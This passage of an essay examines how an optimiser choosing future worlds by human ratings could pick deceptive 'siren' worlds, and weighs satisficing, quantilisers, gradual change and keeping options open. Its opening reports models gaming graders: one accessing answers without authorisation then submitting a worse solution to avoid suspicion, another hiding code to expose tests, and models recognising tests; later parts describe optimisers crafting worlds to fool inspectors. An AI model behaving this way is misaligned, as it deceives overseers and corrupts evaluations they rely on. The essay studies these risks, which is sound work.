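These results don't show how a model would treat people who rate worlds, because they come from coding tasks with an automated grader and the o3 versions had no safety training. Højmark and colleagues also can't rule out that some feature of their documents favoured the grader. But they cite reports of related behaviour in other models. Anthropic reported that a version of Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The evaluation group METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its submissions to reveal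 the tests it had to pass.

The tendency may be hard to remove. A 2025 study by Schoen and others, cited by Højmark and colleagues, found that training against misbehaviour carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders. The model may learn only which behaviour is rewarded in each setting. Some models also recognised the researchers' tests as tests. In one selected example, a model reasoned that it should follow the users' preference because graders would reward it.

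Selecting worlds by their scores is enough for Armstrong's argument, even if the optimiser doesn't aim at the inspectors' approval. The recent evidence makes an optimiser that does aim at their approval more plausible. Such an optimiser would also be more dangerous, because it could adapt when inspectors changed their methods.

### World C chosen on purpose

World C could arise by bad luck, as we have assumed so far, but an optimiser could also pick it deliberately, perhaps because numb people need fewer resources than happy ones.

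A rater who gives World C a 5 per cent chance scores the description that Worlds B and C share at 86. If one in 20 worlds with that description is C, this score is right on average. If the optimiser always picks C, the same score is far too high every time, although neither the description nor the rater has changed. A suspicious rater can assume that C is more likely, but if they think it likely enough to prefer the present, they will also turn down B.

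Visits offer more protection, because one resident who remembered agony would expose World C. An optimiser that had to satisfy visitors would therefore pick a different version of World C. Everyone in it might be numb, so that visitors remembered only having said they were content. Or the harm might affect one person in a million, and a thousand visits would almost certainly miss it.

A bad world can also pass inspection by luck if the optimiser submits enough worlds. A world in which 1 per cent of people suffer has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of passing 1,000 random visits, but if the optimiser submits a million such worlds, about 43 will pass. If one of these wins, investigators can almost always catch it with a fresh set of random visits.

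Proxies may offer the least protection. The inhabitants of World C all report contentment, and a relative or a digital twin who relies on those reports will repeat the rater's mistake. A twin also takes little compute to run, so an optimiser could consult it millions of times and find the worlds it overrates most. Using two proxies helps if their mistakes differ, because they may then disagree about the winner. But if the optimiser maximises their average score, it will favour worlds both overrate. Delegates who can question an honest AI are in a better position if it can tell them what the people in World C feel.

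Combining these methods should help more than using any one alone, because a bad world would then have to look good to readers, visitors and proxies at the same time. In the model, this increases the resources needed for faking, and once faking a good world takes more resources than making one, faking no longer gives the optimiser an advantage. Nobody knows whether any combination would make the feelings of digital people harder to fake than to produce.

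## Searching less hard for the best world

A search for the highest-rated world can select a siren world even if siren worlds are extremely rare. People could therefore leave the ratings as they are and search less hard. Armstrong suggests several ways to do this, each of which lowers the chance of finding an excellent world.

### Accepting a world that is good enough

Armstrong's simplest suggestion is to choose at random among the worlds that inspectors find acceptable. If 999 honest worlds pass inspection for every siren world, a maximiser still picks a siren world, but a random choice does so only once in 1,000 times.

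Choosing at random also stops an optimiser from exploiting a description. If one in 20 worlds that fit the description shared by Worlds B and C is C, a world chosen at random from those that fit has the same chance of being C, so the score of 86 stays right on average.

Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for aiming at a satisfactory outcome instead of the best possible one, as someone does when they view flats only until they find one that is good enough. A commenter on Armstrong's post proposed taking the first acceptable world, and Armstrong agreed that this was better than picking the best of a fixed number of random worlds. In one of Armstrong's examples, one world in 10¹⁰⁰ is acceptable and one in 10¹²⁰ is a siren or marketing world. The best of 10¹⁰¹ random worlds has a 1 in 10¹⁹ chance of being a siren or marketing world, and there is a 1 in 22,000 chance that none of them is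 acceptable. Taking the first world that passes cuts the chance of a siren or marketing world to 1 in 10²⁰, and the search always ends with a world that passed.

The table applies this rule to the earlier models of rating errors, in which an average world is worth 0. About one world in 60 is rated 3 or more.

| Rule | True value, normal errors | True value, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| First world rated 3 or more | 1.8 | 1.3 |
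| Top-rated of 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.65 |
| Top-rated of 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 0.06 |

Satisficing gives up almost half the value of the largest search if people's rating errors are normally distributed, but it does far better than that search if the errors are heavy-tailed. Nobody knows which kind of error people make about strange worlds, so satisficing is the safer choice.

The threshold has to be moderate, though. With heavy-tailed errors, the first world rated 8 or more is worth only about 0.4 on average. In the earlier model of faking, an honest world can look worth at most 4.47 and the best fake looks worth 4.59, so only fakes could pass a threshold of 4.5. A threshold that is too high can also keep the search from ending. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) simulates an agent that repeatedly chooses between uncertain rewards, and finds that the agent never settles on one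 option if it sets the level it counts as satisfactory too high.

Nobody can draw 10¹⁰⁰ worlds at random, so a real search needs some way to produce promising candidates. If that method favours whatever inspectors like, the first acceptable world may be a marketing world. A satisficer also has no reason to prefer an honest world to a fake one that passes. It might even build a maximiser, since maximising is a very effective way to pass a threshold.

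### Choosing between a few real decisions

Searching only 1,000 random worlds would almost certainly avoid siren worlds, but it would probably miss good ones too. Armstrong guesses that finding a good world would take at least a trillion random draws.

Armstrong instead suggests searching only the worlds that people could reach through a few important decisions. With 25 yes-or-no choices, such as whether to turn on each of 25 very different AIs, there are 2²⁵ possible worlds, or about 33 million. If each has a one-in-a-billion chance of being a siren world, the chance that any of them is one is about 3 per cent. Five more decisions would raise it to about 66 per cent.

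Armstrong also requires that none of the 25 AIs be trying to create a world that passes inspection. If one were, it would be running in half the worlds on the list, and each of those could be the result of an unlimited search.

The usefulness of a short list depends on which worlds are on it. A list of 33 million random arrangements of matter would be just as short as the list of realistic worlds, but almost certainly useless. As a commenter pointed out, realistic worlds are more likely to be acceptable because people with human preferences act to bring them about. The list of realistic worlds therefore contains information about what people value that the ratings may lack.

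### Quantilisers and their guarantee

In a 2016 paper, Jessica Taylor, who was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a more precise way to limit a search, called a quantiliser. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the proposal. A quantiliser starts from a base distribution that people trust, such as the plans a human might carry out, weighted by how likely a human is to choose them. It ranks the options by their ratings and picks one at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their base weights. If q is 1, it copies the base distribution. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximiser over the options that the base distribution includes.

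The quantiliser's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. The proof is short:

1. Let D(w) be the base probability of world w, and let c(w) be the harm in it, which is never below zero. The base distribution's expected harm is H = Σ D(w) · c(w).
2. The quantiliser discards everything outside the top fraction q and scales up what is left by 1/q so that the probabilities add up to 1. Its chance of picking any world, Q(w), is therefore at most D(w) ÷ q.
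3. Its expected harm is Σ Q(w) · c(w), which is at most Σ D(w) · c(w) ÷ q, or H ÷ q.

For example, suppose one of 100 equally likely worlds has the highest rating but contains a hidden disaster with a harm of 1,000. The base distribution's expected harm is 10. A maximiser always picks this world, while a quantiliser with q = 0.1 picks it one time in ten, for an expected harm of 100.

The proof assumes nothing about the ratings, so the guarantee holds even if they are badly wrong or someone has designed worlds to exploit them. This makes the guarantee unusually suitable for worlds that people can't rate well.

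Picking the highest-scoring of N random options has a similar guarantee. Gui and colleagues show that it multiplies the probability of an option at quantile u of the scores by N · uᴺ⁻¹, which is never more than N. Expected harm is therefore at most N times the expected harm from a single random pick, so picking the best of 100 has the same limit as a quantiliser with q = 0.01.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that some other compromises between copying people and maximising have no such limit. For example, an agent might subtract points from unusual options, as Yu and colleagues did, and then pick the option with the highest adjusted score. It still chooses a single option, which might contain all the hidden harm.

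### When the guarantee is empty

Suppose siren worlds are one in a billion in the base distribution and good worlds are one in a trillion. The same proof limits the chance of picking either kind.

| Fraction sampled, q | Limit on the chance of a siren world | Limit on the chance of a good world |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 billion |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
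| 1 in a billion | none | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a trillion | none | none |

Sampling from the top 1 per cent is very safe but has almost no chance of finding a good world. To have a real chance, q must be close to one in a trillion, and the guarantee then allows every sample to be a siren world. If siren worlds outrank good ones, every sample will be a siren world, because they fill the whole top billionth.

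A better base distribution would help much more than a better choice of q. If good worlds were one in 1,000 and siren worlds still one in a billion, a quantiliser with q = 1/1,000 would have at most a one in a million chance of picking a siren world. If the good worlds had the highest ratings, it would pick one of them every time. But nobody has such a distribution for strange worlds. The plans that people would normally consider rarely lead to anything like World B, so a quantiliser that used them would be safe mostly because it stayed close to the present.

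A base distribution can also stop being trustworthy. Comments on the LessWrong post *When to use quantilization* give the example of a school that hires at random from teachers whose pupils have high test scores. This limits cheating if only some teachers inflate their pupils' scores, but not if all of them do so as much as they can. Similarly, if AI systems already shape the plans that people consider, some of those plans may have come from a powerful search.

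Another difficulty is that people may know only that ordinary plans turn out well on balance. Suppose that out of 100 worlds, one has a hidden disaster worth −1,000 and another has a hidden benefit worth 1,000, so the hidden effects average zero. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 that keeps the disaster and discards the benefit loses 100 on average. Carey proves that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, and people know only their average, only copying the base distribution has any guarantee. *When to use quantilization* considers this the right model for fully general tasks, whose effects could reach far into the future, and choosing a whole world is surely such a task.

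The experimental results are also mixed. Carey gave agents misleading goals in three simple computer games. One goal rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and the maximising agent leaned until it fell over. Quantilisers, which imitated only the demonstrations that scored best on the misleading goal, beat the maximisers in all three games. The most selective quantiliser also did much better than plain imitation at hopping. But quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including the only one where the guarantee applied.

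It is also unclear how to build a quantiliser. If q is 0.01, a designer can get roughly the right behaviour by drawing a hundred plans and picking the best, but if q is one in a trillion, the designer would have to draw a trillion plans. In a 2026 discussion on Forethought's newsletter, a participant still called training a quantiliser an open problem.

Taylor also shows that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly over repeated choices. With q = 0.1, each choice can make an action up to ten times as likely as it was in the base distribution. Over ten choices, a particular sequence can become 10 billion times as likely, even though every action in it looks normal.

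### Moving in small steps

People could also change the world gradually and rate each change after living with it. Each step would start from a world they already knew, so they would never have to rate a whole unfamiliar world. With 25 yes-or-no choices, deciding one at a time would also mean judging 25 changes instead of 33 million worlds.

Karnofsky considers this much better than inventing utopias and arguing about them. He thinks that someone who lived through the past 300 years one step at a time might feel fine about the modern world. To show how such a process corrects itself, he imagines that great emotional calm becomes easy to achieve. Many people achieve it, others come to feel that this is making the world less interesting, and some of them decide not to follow. He thinks people are right to resist a very different world until they have been through a process like this.

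His "waiting room" world, where each person picks one of four doors, adds a right to return. Some people remember that they can leave by silently reciting a pass code. Others forget the waiting room but find themselves back there after ten years, free to resume their old life or choose another door. Everyone lives long enough to spend about two ordinary lifetimes behind each door.

The type of return would matter a great deal if one door led to World C, because its people report contentment whatever they feel and might never recite the pass code. An automatic return would get them out if it restored their original minds and they could remember what they had felt. Karnofsky also stipulates that people who remember the waiting room can't reliably convince those who have chosen to forget. This respects the choice to forget, but it would also prevent anyone from warning them.

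### Where small steps can lead

People can approve every step in a series and still end up in a world they would have rejected at the start. Suppose the present is worth 60 and each of 40 steps makes the world one point worse by today's standards. If people adapt so that they rate each step as a one-point improvement, the last generation will rate its world at 100, although people today would rate it at 20. Karnofsky's 300-year-old observer could be content because of progress or because of this kind of drift. Investigators could ask people who stayed at an earlier stage, but those people would lack the concepts to judge later stages.

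An optimiser could also choose the path, and if it plans all 25 steps to win approval, it is searching 33 million worlds again, even though people judge only one step at a time. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) describes a subtler form of influence, drawing on the philosopher Agnes Callard's idea of aspiration, in which someone gradually comes to value something they only partly grasp at first. AI systems tend to turn vague hopes into definite plans, which could make a future seem like people's own choice before they understand its drawbacks or alternatives.

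Some steps cannot be undone. If each of 100 steps has a 1 per cent chance of being irreversible, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will be. People could create ten digital people as a first step towards World B and observe how they live, but reversing that step might mean ending ten lives.

The process might also stop too early. If every route from World A to World B passes through a worse stage, people who reverse each bad step will never reach B.

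It could also be very slow. In *How long is the long reflection?*, an essay for Forethought, Torges (2026) argues that AI can speed up learning but not "becoming", the process of changing what one values. If an AI correctly tells someone that they would value a certain crystal structure after enough reflection, they still don't value it now. They would have to live through the change, which can happen only at the speed of human experience. If people need ten years to judge each of 30 steps, the process would take 300 years.

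### Keeping options open

In *What sort of post superintelligence society should we aim for?* (2026), Will MacAskill accepts part of the case for small steps but thinks they are not enough. During a transition to AI far more capable than people, many huge problems would arise at once. Solving them one by one gives no way to decide which matter most, and might favour quick gains over long-term ones.

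MacAskill proposes aiming for "viatopia", an intermediate society on track for a nearly ideal future even if nobody yet knows what that future is. He compares this to lost travellers climbing to higher ground to see where they are. Such a society might have great wealth, little risk of catastrophe, ways to avoid war, and debates in which better arguments tend to win. It would also keep a wide variety of futures possible.

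People could rate this society more easily than World B, because they already know what war, poverty and open debate are like. They would still have to predict whether it would lead somewhere good, as with any description of a process. A reader questioned whether the proposal differs in practice from solving urgent problems, since both would favour peace and prosperity. The reader asked for cases where the two would lead to different actions.

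Waiting also has a problem that MacAskill's travellers don't face. Torges expects that people who have reflected for thousands of years will seem extremely alien to people today, who won't understand or care about the worlds they want. Keeping options open leaves the decision to those successors, whose choice may be no closer to today's values than the optimiser's would have been.

### What settling for less costs

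The value lost by searching less hard depends on how much better the best worlds are than merely good ones. If true values are normally distributed, the loss is modest. Yu and colleagues note that even a perfect rater who picks the best of N options can expect to do at most √(2 ln N) standard deviations better than average. Squaring the number of options raises this limit by only 41 per cent.

If Forethought is right that a few worlds are far better than almost all others, searching less hard would lose much more value. *How hard to achieve is eutopia*, a summary of its argument, adds that a society could miss most of the achievable value in quite subtle ways, so people might settle for a mediocre world without noticing. In an illustration in *No Easy Eutopia*, Forethought assumes a 20 per cent risk of extinction and uses figures implying that surviving futures reach only a tenth of their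 possible value. Eliminating the risk of extinction would then gain 2 per cent of the achievable value, while making the surviving futures as good as possible would gain 72 per cent.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* also gives a reason not to abandon deliberate search. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, yet aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. Random choice among acceptable pieces of metal would never have produced flight. But nobody has a test for World B as good as the engineers' test of whether an aircraft flew.

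Suppose a cautious search is sure to find a world worth 1, while an unlimited search finds either an excellent world worth 100 or a siren world worth −100. The unlimited search is better on average only if its chance of finding the excellent world is above 50.5 per cent. If the siren world is worth −1,000, that chance must be above 91 per cent. The case for caution is stronger still if people can start with the modest world and search further later.
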